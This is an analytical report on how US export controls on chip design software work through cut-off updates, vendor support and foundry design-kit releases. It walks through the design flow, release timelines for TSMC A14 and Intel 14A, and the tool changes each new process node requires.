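# Updates, vendor support and node-matched releases as leverage in export controls on chip design software

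## Chip design software, process kits and what a frozen installation is

Engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software to design, simulate and check a chip before a factory makes it. Until the 1970s, engineers drew circuits on graph paper and technicians cut the patterns out of red film with knives (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, *The EDA Primer*, 2026). AMD's MI455X, a recent chip for running AI models, has 320 billion transistors, far too many to lay out by hand. Most EDA software comes from three companies: Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens EDA, the US-based arm of Germany's Siemens. US export rules apply to all three. Since 2019 the US government has used those rules to restrict what the companies may supply, at first to the Chinese technology company Huawei and in May 2025 to customers throughout China.

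An export rule can stop future deliveries of chip design software, but it does not remove programs that a customer has already installed on its own servers. The harm to a design team depends on how often it needs something new from the vendor, so it helps to know what the programs do and which files they use.

### Foundries, nodes and process design kits

Nvidia, AMD and most other designers of AI chips don't own factories. They send finished designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. TSMC in Taiwan is the largest foundry, and SMIC is the leading one in mainland China. Each generation of a foundry's manufacturing process is called a process node and has a name such as "7 nm" or "3 nm". The number doesn't measure an actual length. Two foundries' 7 nm nodes are different processes, so engineers must redo much of a layout drawn for one before the other can use it.

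What ties a design to a node is the process design kit (PDK), the foundry's files that describe the process to the design tools. The foundry hands them over under a confidentiality agreement and keeps the actual recipe, the temperatures and chemistries, to itself. Designers work mostly with standard cells, which are ready-drawn layouts of logic gates and other small circuits that the software sets side by side in rows. A library for TSMC's 2 nm node holds tens of thousands of them. Wong and colleagues list the main contents of a kit, and each file feeds a particular step of the design work:

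| File in the kit | What it holds | Where designers use it |
|---|---|---|
| Cell outlines (LEF) | Size and pin positions of each standard cell, and areas that wires must avoid | Placement and routing |
| Timing libraries (LIB) | Delay, power use and noise tolerance of each cell | Synthesis, timing and power analysis |
| Transistor models (SPICE) | Electrical behavior of single transistors | Simulation of analog circuits |
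| Extraction decks | How to work out the resistance and capacitance of a wire from its shape | Extraction |
| Rule decks | Limits on widths, spacings and densities, and tests of the wiring | Layout checks |

The foundry supplies the process kit, the software vendor supplies the program that reads it, and the versions of the two must be compatible.

### One accelerator from description to tape-out

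An AI accelerator mostly multiplies matrices. It does this with many thousands of copies of a small circuit that multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. Following one of these circuits through the design tools shows what each tool contributes.

Engineers begin by describing what the unit does, usually in a language called SystemVerilog. This description, called register-transfer level (RTL) code, specifies how data moves and changes on each tick of the clock, such as taking in two numbers, multiplying, adding and storing. A checking program lists likely mistakes in the code. The design team writes only about 20 to 30% of a large chip's RTL from scratch and reuses or licenses the rest, including memory controllers and the interfaces that link chips together.

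The next step is simulation. The simulator takes the RTL and a testbench, which is a program that generates inputs and contains the right answers, and produces a record of every mismatch and figures for how much of the design the tests have exercised. For the multiplier, the testbench might supply millions of random pairs of numbers. Formal tools take the same RTL and a property, such as that two signals are never on together, and produce either a proof that the property holds for every possible input or a counterexample. Whole chips are too big to simulate at a useful speed, so teams also load the RTL onto special hardware called emulators, which run about a thousand times faster. A flagship AI chip needs 6 to 12 months of continuous emulation, according to *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026). Checking can take up to 70% of the effort in a project, and hardly any of it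 uses the PDK, because simulation does not require knowing which foundry will make the chip.

That changes with synthesis. The synthesis tool takes in the RTL, the foundry's timing libraries and targets for speed, area and power. It produces a netlist, which lists the standard cells and the connections between them. Our multiplier is now a few thousand gates. An equivalence checker then proves that the RTL and the netlist compute the same thing, in case the synthesis tool has introduced an error.

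In placement and routing, the tool takes the netlist, the cell outlines and a floorplan of the die and produces a layout with a position for every cell and a shape for every wire, including the branching network that carries the clock signal. Kundojjala and colleagues say this stage takes two to three months and dozens of iterations.

The wires now have real lengths, and at advanced nodes the wires slow a signal more than the gates do. An extraction tool therefore takes in the layout and the foundry's extraction deck and puts out the resistance and capacitance of every wire. Timing analysis combines those values with the netlist, the timing libraries and the intended clock speed, and puts out the slack of each path, meaning the time to spare:

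slack = clock period − (delay through gates and wires + setup time)

Setup time is how long the data must hold steady before the next clock tick. Suppose the clock runs at 2 GHz, a period of 500 picoseconds. If the multiplier's slowest path takes 480 picoseconds and the setup time is 30, the data arrives 10 picoseconds too late (a slack of −10), and the multiplier will give wrong answers at that speed. The tool also checks that data does not change too soon after a tick, a fault that slowing the clock does not fix. It repeats both checks for each combination of manufacturing variation, voltage and temperature in which the chip must work. Kundojjala and colleagues put the number at 5 to 7 for a 28 nm design and at 20 to 30 or more for 3 nm.

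Power analysis uses the layout, the extracted values and an estimate of how often each part switches to map the voltage that reaches each cell and the currents in the wires. Accelerators are a difficult case because thousands of multipliers switch together, which makes the local voltage sag and slows down cells that passed the timing test.

Two layout checks remain. The design rule check compares the layout with the foundry's rule deck and lists the places that the factory could not print reliably. At 3 nm there are more than 25,000 rules. The layout-versus-schematic check extracts a netlist from the drawn shapes and compares it with the intended one, which catches missing connections and short circuits.

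Signoff is the final set of these checks, covering timing, power and layout, that a design must pass before the foundry accepts it. The foundry decides which tools can be used for signoff. TSMC, for example, asks for a layout that passes in Calibre, the checking program from Siemens EDA. Once everything passes, the team exports the layout as a single file, in GDSII format or its successor OASIS, and hands it to the foundry, a step called tape-out. After that, fixing an error in the circuit requires a new set of masks, so a team has good reason to distrust a checking tool that is even slightly out of date.

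### Who sells the tools

Estimates of the three vendors' share of the world market range from about 70% to over 85%, largely because analysts count different things. TrendForce's *China Revenue at Risk as U.S. Curbs Slam EDA Giants* (2025) gives Synopsys 31%, Cadence 30% and Siemens EDA 13% for 2024, or 74% together. Kundojjala and colleagues put the share above 85% for 2025, based on revenues of $8 billion for Synopsys, $5.3 billion for Cadence and an estimated $2.2 to 2.5 billion for Siemens EDA in a market of about $18 billion. Their figure covers licensed circuit blocks and emulators as well as software. It also includes Ansys, an engineering-simulation company that Synopsys bought in July 2025 and that earns most of its money outside the chip industry, so the figure somewhat overstates the vendors' share of the chip design market. The industry is still growing. SEMI, its trade association,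 reported revenue of $5.7 billion for the first quarter of 2026.

The three hold about 80% of the Chinese market. Reinsch and Junusova (2025), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, take that number from the Shanghai consultancy ICwise, which put the share at 90% in 2021 and about 80% in 2023, though elsewhere in the report they write "nearly 70 percent". Stewart Randall, a consultant who helps Western technology firms expand in East Asia, also gave around 80% in TechNode (2025). The share may have fallen since. Synopsys's revenue in China, excluding Ansys, fell 22% in its 2025 financial year, and its managers said that the customers they cannot sell to are turning to local suppliers. The largest local supplier, Empyrean, is still small, with 2025 revenue of 1.325 billion yuan, about 1.5% of the world market, according to *华大九天三重驱动突破成长瓶颈 EDA国产替代加速* (2026), an article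 on the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN.

Market share understates the dependence in two ways. Revenue figures leave out pirated copies, which Randall, writing in TechNode (2019), called extremely common among purely domestic Chinese firms. Overall share also obscures that dependence is greatest at the steps the foundry influences. According to Kundojjala and colleagues, Synopsys's PrimeTime accounts for over 90% of timing signoff worldwide, and Calibre for over 85% of layout checking. TrendForce, citing the Chinese outlet 36Kr, reports that more than 90% of chip designers in China use Calibre.

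### What a frozen installation has lost

A frozen installation is EDA software that still runs but receives no updates, fixes or vendor support. Press accounts of a "ban on chip design software" often fail to distinguish three losses that can happen separately.

Most contracts for chip design software today are time-based licenses, which cover the program and its updates for a fixed term. When the term ends, the customer loses the right to use either.

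If a customer loses access to updates, the installed software still works as before, but the customer gets no bug fixes, releases matched to new nodes, or features for new types of transistor. If the foundry then issues a rule deck that relies on a check the old version lacks, the customer can't run that check, even with a valid license.

A customer can also lose access to the vendor's application engineers, who help customers choose, set up and debug the tools on real projects. A team could in principle have the newest release but no vendor engineer to ask for help when the routing tool fails to finish a crowded part of the die.

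The restrictions of May 2025 cut off updates and support but left Chinese customers the right to run software they had already installed. Kirkland & Ellis' client note *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025) explains that the measures did not affect software already installed on premises in China but prohibited updates, patches and other services. Caixin Global (2025) reported the same split at Siemens EDA, which suspended downloads and updates for mainland customers while existing licenses stayed usable. Reinsch and Junusova describe an earlier, narrower case. After the United States restricted tools for gate-all-around transistors, the newest transistor type, in August 2022, many Chinese customers could keep using software they had downloaded but no longer got updates or technical support. This loss of support can only have applied to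 part of the vendors' range, since China remained a major customer throughout.

License expiry sets only a loose outer limit on how long a frozen installation can be used. A former employee of a Belgian subsidiary of HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design arm, told DIGITIMES Asia that in 2019 the company bought an enormous number of ten-year licenses. If the account is right, those copies stay lawful until about 2029. Expiry doesn't limit a firm willing to use pirated software. Access to a foundry is a separate constraint, since a company with every license and update may still find no foundry that is allowed to make its chip.

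### The claim and its rival

This report tests the claim that export controls on EDA software work mainly by stopping what vendors keep supplying, and much less by denying copies that customers already have. The Financial Times said in 2025 that the ban would probably not stop Chinese companies from using their existing software, but would cut off the updates and technical support they needed to keep designing chips for manufacture in Taiwan, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. ban on EDA software hits Chinese tech companies hard*. Xiaomi, which had just launched a 3 nm phone processor, was among the companies most exposed. In 2019, Randall had described the slower version of the same effect, in which HiSilicon's designs would come out later and fall behind because its competitors would keep receiving patches and improvements and it would not.

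The opposing view is that installed copies remain good enough for years. Randall accepted much of this in the 2019 article, writing "This isn't a disaster right away" because HiSilicon already had the tools and its engineers knew how to use them. Randall expected new chips from the company through 2020. The former employee's account supports this view more strongly, since the tools that HiSilicon reportedly stocked up on already supported 7 nm. Commercial customers have also relied on old versions before. When vendors still sold perpetual licenses, many customers skipped the annual maintenance fee during downturns and could "coast on old versions", as Kundojjala and colleagues put it. This precedent is limited, because those customers could start paying again as soon as they needed a new release.

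Randall's 2025 article reports that Huawei's Ascend chips, the best-known Chinese AI accelerators, still relied on imported EDA tools years after Huawei lost the right to buy them. Both camps can cite this. Old copies may have remained useful for years, or Huawei may have kept getting newer ones, since Randall also notes that Chinese firms use shell companies to import technology they cannot buy openly.

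Both sides agree that a frozen installation keeps working, but they disagree about how quickly it stops being useful. That depends largely on its node reach, the newest process node for which it can complete signoff. A company that has to follow TSMC to each new node will run into this limit at its next project. For a company whose only foundry is SMIC, the installation becomes less useful more slowly, as SMIC changes its process.

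## How foundries and software vendors keep their releases in step

Foundries share data about a new manufacturing process with software vendors years before any factory sells chips made on it. The vendors need the time because a new process usually brings transistors, wires or layout rules that their existing tools can't handle. Chip companies need it too, since they want a finished design ready when production starts. They all keep to the same timetable by following releases of the process design kit (PDK). Ali Farhang, who oversees the kits at Intel's foundry business, compares their release cycle to a clock in Design & Reuse's *What Is the Intel 14A PDK 0.9, and Why Does It Matter*, an interview from November 2026. Each version marks a stage in the maturity of the process, and Intel's researchers, the tool vendors and the customers plan around it.

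For a team with a frozen installation, what matters is how often a new kit really needs a new tool.

### From first data to volume production

TSMC's A14 process, a 1.4 nm-class node unveiled in April 2025, is partway through this cycle. That month, Synopsys (2025) reported "early collaboration" on software for A14, while its tools for two nodes closer to production, N2P and A16, already had TSMC's certification. James (2025), in *EDA Companies Throw Support Behind TSMC's New A14 Process*, overstated the progress on A14, writing that all three big vendors already had certified tools for the node when Synopsys had announced only the start of the work.

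According to I-Connect007's *Cadence, TSMC Team on AI-Driven Flows and IP for Advanced Nodes, 3DFabric*, Cadence was already developing its A14 design flow in September 2025, before the release of the first A14 kit, which TSMC planned for later that year. Synopsys (2025) announced similar work the same month. The vendors can start this early because TSMC shares technical details of the process with them. TSMC says selected vendors work with its design technology teams on tool features for planned nodes.

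Some process features are useless without matching software. Bhattacharya (2026) writes in *Process Design Kits*, an article on Synopsys's website, that Intel's PowerVia, which delivers power through the back of the chip, needed new methods of layout, routing and checking. Venkat Ramasubramanian of Intel Foundry says in the article that if the tools can't express an innovation, "customers are not going to get the full benefit." Both companies were promoting their partnership, but the point is hard to dispute, because routing software can't place wires on the back of the chip unless it was written to handle them.

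Foundries number trial versions of a kit below 1.0. The numbering isn't standardized, but a version near 0.1 typically contains predicted transistor behavior and provisional layout rules, enough to roughly estimate a chip's size and speed. By 0.5 the foundry has usually measured some test wafers, and customers can work on test circuits. Customers tend to begin designing products at 0.9. Ben Sell, who leads development of Intel's 14A process, says in the Design & Reuse interview that many customers wait for that version to start a design. A design started then can enter the factory at about the time Intel certifies the process for production. The foundry releases version 1.0 when it is confident about manufacturing in high volume.

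Some customers start sooner. Design & Reuse's *Analog Bits to Participate in a Customer Test Chip Tapeout* reported plans for an A14 test chip before version 0.9 was out. Starting a real product early is riskier. AnySilicon, a chip industry website, lists rule changes, model updates and late rework among the problems with an unstable kit, and says a small change can be very expensive for some chips, including AI accelerators.

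TSMC began certifying A14 tools well before version 0.9. In April 2026, Siemens' *Solido and AI-powered EDA* (2026) announced that TSMC had certified its circuit simulator for A14, while Synopsys (2026) was extending its power analysis tools from A16 to A14. *Cadence expands TSMC partnership for AI and HPC design* (Chakraborty, 2026) reported that Cadence had certified design flows by September. At a Munich workshop on November 24, a TSMC speaker announced that version 0.9 was ready for customers to begin designing, as Design & Reuse's *TSMC opens its 1.4nm A14 node to chip designs* reported.

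By then Cadence and Synopsys had certified their complete flows on an Arm processor core, and Siemens still had some tools in progress. These details come from 快科技's *台积电1.4nm制程取得重大进展！客户可以开始设计芯片了* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site, which also gives TSMC's production plan. Risk production, meaning manufacture before the process has fully proved itself, should start in the second half of 2027 and volume production in the second half of 2028. Counting back from that plan gives the following lead times:

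| A14 milestone | Date | Months before volume production |
|---|---|---|
| Synopsys at work on A14 tools | April 2025 | 38 to 44 |
| Siemens' simulator certified | April 2026 | 26 to 32 |
| Cadence's certified flows announced | September 2026 | 21 to 27 |
| PDK 0.9 ready, two vendors' full flows certified | November 2026 | 19 to 25 |

The ranges allow for a start at any time between July and December 2028. They will grow if TSMC runs late.

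Intel's 14A process has a similar schedule. Intel (2025) announced in April of that year that lead customers had an early version of the process design kit. Customers had version 0.5 by May 2026, according to Jeong (2026), in *Intel Accelerates 1.4nm Foundry Push, Targets Mass Production in 2029*. By mid-August, Siemens, Cadence, Synopsys and the test equipment maker Keysight had certified tools or simulation support for the node, according to Design & Reuse's *Intel 14A Design Ecosystem Gains Support from Major EDA Partners*. Version 0.9 of the kit came out in October. In December, Intel's finance chief expected version 1.0 soon, and the company planned risk production of its own chips for 2027, according to 快科技's *英特尔14A制程计划公布* (2026). Jeong gave 2029 as the date for mass production, but Shilov (2026), in *Intel commits to 14A mass production in 2028*, reported in July that Intel had moved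 it up to 2028. That puts the certified tools 16 to 28 months ahead of volume production.

At both foundries, certified tools appear about two years before volume production, which helps a customer who loses updates. Suppose a company had certified A14 tools in December 2026 and the vendors cut it off soon after. Leaving aside whether US rules would let it have those tools or use TSMC, its software would still match a process that won't reach volume production until 2028. The software might also work for A13, the follow-on node due in volume in 2029, because TSMC says customers can move a design from A14 to A13 without changing the design flow.

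The main risk is a kit revision during the design work. The company would have started on version 0.9, and TSMC would then issue version 1.0 and later updates, which can come late in a project. Intel released version 1.0 of the kit for its 18A process in July 2024 and planned to launch the process in 2025, at most 17 months later (Sell 2024, *Continued Momentum for Intel 18A*). If a late revision needed a newer tool, the company would be stuck after paying for most of the design work.

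### What certification covers

TSMC runs its full certification program with Cadence, Siemens EDA and Synopsys, although 13 vendors belonged to its wider software alliance in April 2026. It certifies tools separately for each node and each design step. Its list for A14 has 13 categories, including placement and routing, timing, power, layout checks, extraction and simulation. The list for A16 adds heat analysis. A certificate for N2P doesn't carry over to A14, so a vendor has to repeat the work at every node.

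According to Siemens, a certificate means that a tool's results match real silicon closely enough for designers to rely on them. It does not cover features or benchmark scores. For a brand new node, there is less real silicon to compare against. When Siemens announced the A14 certificate for its simulator, version 0.9 of the design kit was seven months away and risk production more than a year away, so TSMC can only have compared the results with its own models and whatever test wafers it had by then. As those models change, vendors have to show again that their tools agree with them. Cadence announced certified A14 flows in September 2026, and *TSMC Opens Its 1.4nm A14 Chip Node for Design* (Faisal, 2026) reported in November that Cadence and Synopsys had completed certification for version 0.9 specifically.

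TSMC also issues reference flows, which set out the sequence of tools and methods for a whole job, such as designing a custom circuit. According to Siemens, the A14 flow for custom circuits includes simulations of how transistors age and heat themselves. A team following the newest flow therefore needs tools that can run those simulations.

All this makes the relationship between vendor and foundry hard to replace. Reinsch and Junusova list it as one of the reasons start-ups struggle to enter the market. Even a new vendor with a good router needs a foundry willing to share unfinished process data and check the results.

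### What an older tool does with a newer file

When a tool is too old for a kit, it may stop with an error, skip an instruction it doesn't recognize, or finish the job and give a wrong answer. An error is the least harmful, because the engineers know at once that something is wrong. Commercial kits are confidential, but the kit for a 130 nm process from SkyWater, a US foundry, is public. Volunteers who adapted it for free design tools have recorded several of these failures.

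Technology files list the chip's layers and the rules for drawing and connecting shapes on them. According to a change note on foss-eda-tools, a public code archive, the open kit's developers added a keyword to the technology file for Magic, a free layout program, to force users to update to version 8.3.99. They also used a command that Magic had gained only one version earlier. Forcing the update was a sensible precaution, because some programs keep running when something they need is missing. In a log on foss-eda-tools, Magic failed to load the kit's startup file and printed that it was "continuing without" it. The cause was a wrong file path, not an old version, but anyone who missed that line would have kept working without the kit's settings.

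Commercial routers can behave similarly. Their technology files may include newer rules as optional properties, which an older router can ignore without stopping. It then draws wires that break the new rule. An up-to-date rule deck will find these wires later, so the result is extra repair work rather than a faulty chip.

The rule deck is a program written in the checking tool's own language. If it contains a command that the installed version doesn't support, the tool normally stops before it checks anything. An engineer can delete the unsupported lines and get a clean result, but the tool then doesn't check the rules in those lines. The foundry may still catch the errors with its own checks. For example, SkyWater's release notes mention a deck that only the foundry uses. A layout that fails at this point causes a delay, but the foundry hasn't made any masks yet.

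Mismatched device models are dangerous because a simulation can finish normally and still give wrong results. A simulator has the general equations for a transistor built in, and the foundry's process design kit supplies the numbers that fit those equations to one process. If the foundry switches to a newer set of equations that an older simulator doesn't contain, the run fails. If the foundry only adds a parameter, the simulator may print a warning, ignore the parameter and complete the run without the effect it described.

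Extraction tables, from which the tool calculates wire resistance and capacitance, often come in a compiled form, and an older version of the tool may be unable to open a newer file. It's worse if the tool opens the file and leaves out a correction for which it has no code. Take the multiplier from the earlier timing example, with a clock period of 500 picoseconds and a setup time of 30. Suppose that an old tool reports a path delay of 465 picoseconds, of which the wires account for 200:

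reported slack = 500 − (465 + 30) = +5

The path passes. Now suppose the missing correction would have added 5% to the wire delay, or 10 picoseconds:

true slack = 500 − (475 + 30) = −5

The finished chip will be too slow, and timing analysis can't reveal the problem because it uses the same extracted values. The team may not find out until it tests the first chips.

Kits also contain small programs that draw transistors and other devices automatically, and these depend on software versions too. In the post *what versions of python and python packages are needed*, Curt, a new user of the free layout tool KLayout, reported errors from most of these programs in both the SkyWater kit and another open kit. The SkyWater kit was calling a function that the installed software package didn't have.

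Designers sometimes have reason not to upgrade their tools. More than 15 years ago, a designer wrote on Cadence Community, the vendor's user forum, that IBM's fab service had advised staying with the tool versions it had tested until the next patch of its kit. Universities also keep old versions available. CMC's *Launch CAD Tools*, a guide from the Canadian organization that supplies universities with design software, lists three 2023 releases of Cadence's digital design package and earlier versions of its synthesis tool. One likely reason is that kits of different ages need tools of different ages. An installation that no longer gets updates is therefore no handicap while the kit stays the same.

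### How often foundries revise a kit

If foundries revised their kits every month and every revision needed a new tool, a frozen installation would be unable to use the foundry's latest kit within weeks. Richardson and Aarne estimate in *Holes In the Chip Design Software Export Controls*, an article in the China-focused newsletter ChinaTalk, that foundries update their kits about once a month on average, with a range from every few weeks to every three months. They base this estimate on what four Chinese writers said online, not on foundry records.

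SkyWater's release notes are such a record, if only for an old process. They list seven dated releases over 18 months:

| Version | Date | Days since previous | Example of what changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0.0 | March 30, 2018 | – | First trial release |
| 0.1.0 | April 30, 2018 | 31 | Two decks for wiring checks and extraction combined |
| 0.1.1 | May 1, 2018 | 1 | Memory devices added to the rule deck |
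| 0.1.2 | May 15, 2018 | 14 | Rule deck corrected so that memory blocks pass |
| 1.0.0 | June 22, 2018 | 38 | Missing resistance values added to a capacitor model |
| 1.1.0 | April 12, 2019 | 294 | A high-precision resistor restored |
| 1.3.0 | September 27, 2019 | 168 | 20-volt devices and 25 new layout rules added |

SkyWater's releases up to version 1.0 came an average of 21 days apart. After that, the average gap was 231 days, or between seven and eight months. The numbering jumps from 1.1 to 1.3, so SkyWater may have issued a version 1.2 that the notes omit, which would reduce the later average to about five months.

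An advanced process probably changes more often than a 130 nm one, and Richardson and Aarne write that vendors update their tools more often for advanced nodes. The main versions are still many months apart. TSMC planned the first A14 kit for late 2025 and had version 0.9 ready in November 2026. Intel's customers already had version 0.5 of the 14A kit in May 2026 and got 0.9 in October. Foundries don't publicize the smaller patches in between, so these nodes could still get monthly patches. The only dated record here for a kit past version 1.0 points to two or three revisions a year at most.

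The number of revisions also matters less than the number that need new software. From the first release to the last, SkyWater's notes list the same version of Cadence's layout editor, Virtuoso, and the same 2017 version of Calibre, which also ran the 25 new rules in version 1.3.0. Only the requirement for Cadence's Spectre simulator changed, from a version 17 release to version 18.1 in the final kit. That kit also included new device models, though the notes don't link the two changes. A team that lost all updates in March 2018 could thus have run SkyWater's layout checks for at least another 18 months, but its simulator would have been older than the version the final kit required.

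Richardson and Aarne also claim that updates to the kit verify the customer's software license and so expose pirates. This is probably a misunderstanding. Neither SkyWater's notes nor the Intel interview mentions a license check among the contents of a kit, and SkyWater's kit works with free tools such as Magic, which need no license key. Vendors build license checks into their own programs, which is consistent with the case Richardson and Aarne mention of hacked license keys for Synopsys software.

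A foundry controls who receives its design kit, so a company with pirated tools still has to get the current files from the foundry. The foundry can also require a recent tool version for signoff. That would block companies using old pirated copies as well as those with valid licenses but no access to updates.

### An outside foundry and a domestic one

Most of TSMC's customers worldwide have current tools and want the newest process features, so it has little reason to hold back a better model or a new rule because one customer's software can't read it. Richardson and Aarne write that foundries generally support only the latest version of a kit. If TSMC applies that strictly, a customer with a frozen installation can't count on finishing a project with the files it started with. Its safest option is an older node, where revisions are rarer and usually smaller, but its chip will then be slower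 or less efficient than those its competitors can make.

SMIC is in a different position because many of its customers face the same restrictions. It can write its kits for the tool versions they already have, much as SkyWater stayed with a 2017 version of Calibre. If SMIC needs a new layout rule, its engineers can often build it from commands the old checker supports, though the check may run more slowly. They can also fit the transistor data to equations in the old simulator. The kit and the tools will still match, but the results will be less accurate, so designers will have to leave larger safety margins.

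A foundry also chooses which vendors' tools its kit supports. SkyWater's notes exclude Synopsys's HSPICE simulator, and the first public version of its kit lacked the files that Virtuoso and Calibre need, according to SkyWater's *Known Issues*. SMIC could likewise add files for Chinese-made tools to its kit.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much of this SMIC does, because its kits are confidential. Its customers also don't all have the same software versions, so SMIC would have to settle on an old one that nearly everyone has or maintain separate decks for customers who can still buy updates. Calibre's dominance in China makes this a little easier, since a single family of rule decks covers most designers.

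SMIC can keep its design kit compatible with old software only while its manufacturing process changes slowly. If it adopts a type of transistor or wiring that the old tools can't represent, rewriting a rule deck won't help, and its customers will need new software as much as TSMC's do. But SMIC can delay that change until its customers have tools that support it.

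## What new process nodes and AI accelerators demand of the tools

Since about 2012, six changes in chip manufacturing have required new code in the design tools. Some of these changes prevent a team with older software from finishing a layout, while others only make its chip slower or larger than a competitor's.

### From split masks to nanosheets

A lithography machine prints each layer of a chip by shining light through a mask. At the 20 nm node, the machines used light with a wavelength of 193 nm and couldn't reliably print lines less than about 80 nm apart, measured center to center, but TSMC's 20 nm process needed lines 64 nm apart. Foundries therefore split the shapes of a dense layer between two masks and exposed the wafer twice. This is called double patterning, or multi-patterning when there are more masks.

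The design tools then had to make sure that the shapes could be divided between two masks. In this step, which engineers call coloring, two shapes that are too close together for one mask must get different colors. Suppose shapes A, B and C are all too close to each other. If A is red and B is blue, C can be neither, so the layout can't be printed with two masks. The same happens with any loop of an odd number of shapes. Routers written before 20 nm drew such loops freely, and checkers from the same period passed them because they measured each gap separately. The two masks also never line up perfectly. A small shift brings some wires closer to their neighbors and raises the capacitance between them, so vendors had to add this effect to extraction and timing analysis.

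At 16 and 14 nm, foundries replaced the flat transistor with the FinFET, whose channel stands up from the wafer as a thin fin. A designer could give a flat transistor almost any width, but a FinFET must have a whole number of fins. Simulators needed new equations to model it, and extraction tools had to calculate the capacitance around the fins. Analog designers could not design for these nodes without these updates. Tools that work with whole logic gates needed fewer changes because they use the foundry's timing libraries instead of modeling transistors directly, though placement tools had to keep cells aligned with the grid of fins.

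Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which TSMC introduced in a later version of its 7 nm process and used widely at 5 nm, made some of the designer's work easier. With its 13.5 nm wavelength, one exposure can replace several, so fewer layers need coloring. Much of the new software was for preparing masks, which is the foundry's job. Wire resistance was a bigger problem for designers' tools, because wires had become thin enough to slow the fastest circuits. Vendors added support for via pillars, ladders of parallel connections between layers that lower the resistance. A router without this feature can still finish the chip, but some paths will be slower.

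Samsung's 3 nm process uses gate-all-around transistors, but TSMC's 3 nm processes still use FinFETs, though people often write that all 3 nm processes are gate-all-around. TSMC changed transistors only at 2 nm. This matters for export controls because Xiaomi's 3 nm phone processor, made by TSMC, didn't need the gate-all-around software that the United States had restricted in 2022.

TSMC changed the arrangement of cells at 3 nm. Placement tools had long relied on rows of equal height, so that a cell could go into any row. TSMC's FinFlex option alternates tall rows, for fast cells with more fins, with short rows, for cells that save power. To speed up a gate on a slow path, the tool may have to move it to a tall row, and the extra wire can cancel out the gain. A placement tool that handles only equal rows can't make this tradeoff. TSMC also offers a uniform arrangement, so a team with such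 a tool could still use the node but would lose speed or density.

In a gate-all-around transistor, current flows through a stack of thin sheets, each wrapped by the gate. Simulators and extraction tools again need new models, and the engineers who draw standard cells and memories need them most. For placement and routing, the new transistor is probably a smaller change than double patterning was, since the libraries hide most of it. However, designs still mix different kinds of cells. Cadence has tuned its synthesis and placement tools to the cell architecture of TSMC's newest nodes. A14 will also have "Boost Cells", and Shilov (2026), in *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design*, reported a promised speed gain of 14% or a power saving of 23% over N2P. A team whose tools can't choose well among these cells will get less of that gain.

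### Power from the back of the wafer

Moving the power supply to the back of the wafer affects almost every tool after synthesis. In most chips, current enters through the top metal layers and passes down through a dozen or more others to reach the transistors. The supply wires take up space that signals could use, and their resistance lowers the voltage. Engineers call this loss IR drop, since it equals current (I) times resistance (R). According to *GIF* (2026), a paper on predicting the loss from a layout, IR drop often determines whether a routed design meets its timing targets.

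Power supply wires on the back of the wafer can be thick and don't compete with most signal wires for space. Intel already ships chips with backside power on its 18A process, while in November TSMC was still targeting 2026 for its version, A16, according to *Backside Power Delivery, Explained* (Sean, 2026).

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CSCO*, compared the two arrangements on simulated layouts of the Arm Cortex-A7, a small processor core with about 108,000 cells. The supply was 0.75 volts and the target speed 2 GHz, or 500 picoseconds per clock tick. With power from the front, the core lost 170 millivolts, or 23% of its supply. With power from the back it lost 18. The worst slack improved from −194 to −81 picoseconds, and adding the shortfall to the clock period gives the speed that the core could actually reach:

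front power: 1 ÷ (500 + 194) ps = 1.44 GHz

back power: 1 ÷ (500 + 81) ps = 1.72 GHz

Removing supply wires from the front has a side effect, because they also shield signal wires from each other. Without them, a switching wire disturbs its neighbors two to four times as strongly. On the Cortex-A7, the number of connections for which interference made up more than 40% of the delay rose from 7 to 17, and the number with voltage bumps above 30% of the supply rose from 5 to 27. Older routers, written for front power, don't leave extra space between these signal wires because the supply wires always shielded them.

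The back also has some room for clock and signal wires, which reach it through tiny vertical connections in the silicon. Wider power stripes reduce the voltage loss but leave less of this room. On a small encryption circuit, the widest stripes that Wang and colleagues tried cut the loss from 15.8 to 13.6 millivolts, but the worst slack fell from −60 to −67 picoseconds. Designers usually plan the power grid, then build the clock network and then route the signals, so they set the power stripes before they know which signals need the space. Wang and colleagues wrote a program that plans all three together. Using it, they got the Cortex-A7 to 1.96 GHz with only five cases of excessive interference.

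Power analysis software must now trace current through layers on the back of the chip that it did not previously model. In *PROBE3.0*, Choi, Jung, Kahng and colleagues (2023) worked around this by deleting all the signal and clock wires from a finished layout, drawing the backside power stripes on the two lowest front layers, and rescaling the resistance tables to match. This produced a map of voltage loss, but only for a layout without its signal and clock wires.

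In 2026, Wang and colleagues still had to write their own description of the back layers, model of the vertical connections and voltage-loss program, because commercial tools "do not natively support double-sided flows". Yet Synopsys had announced certified backside routing for A16 in April 2025. The commercial feature may work only with TSMC's confidential kit, or the researchers may have had older versions of the tools. Their work suggests that a skilled team can imitate much of a missing feature with scripts. But their largest circuit had 182,000 cells, they defined the back layers themselves, and no foundry had to accept the result.

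TSMC's A16 connects the power supply on the back of the chip directly to the transistors and keeps the gate density of N2P, so customers may not have to redesign their cells on a large scale, according to 李, in *专为AI高性能计算设计，台积电1.6nm级A16工艺目标Q4量产*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. Design tools still have to handle both sides of the chip and check that the back wiring doesn't overheat, which Synopsys lists among its certified features for A16. Cadence was still adding backside routing for the node in September 2024, so a Cadence installation that stopped receiving updates that month would probably have lacked it. Its owner could choose a node without backside power, such as N2P or A14.

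The table lists the options for a team that lacks the code for each change. The last column is a judgment based on how the tools work.

| Change | First TSMC node | What a team can do without the new code |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-patterning | 20 nm | Assign masks by hand on small circuits, but not on a whole chip |
| FinFETs | 16 nm | Reuse finished cells, but not simulate new analog circuits |
| EUV layers | 7 nm (later version) | Finish most layouts, with slower critical wires |
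| Mixed cell heights | 3 nm | Use uniform rows and lose speed or density |
| Gate-all-around transistors | 2 nm | Place and route finished cells if the foundry accepts the tools |
| Backside power | A16 | Write scripts for small studies, or pick another node |

### What accelerators add at any node

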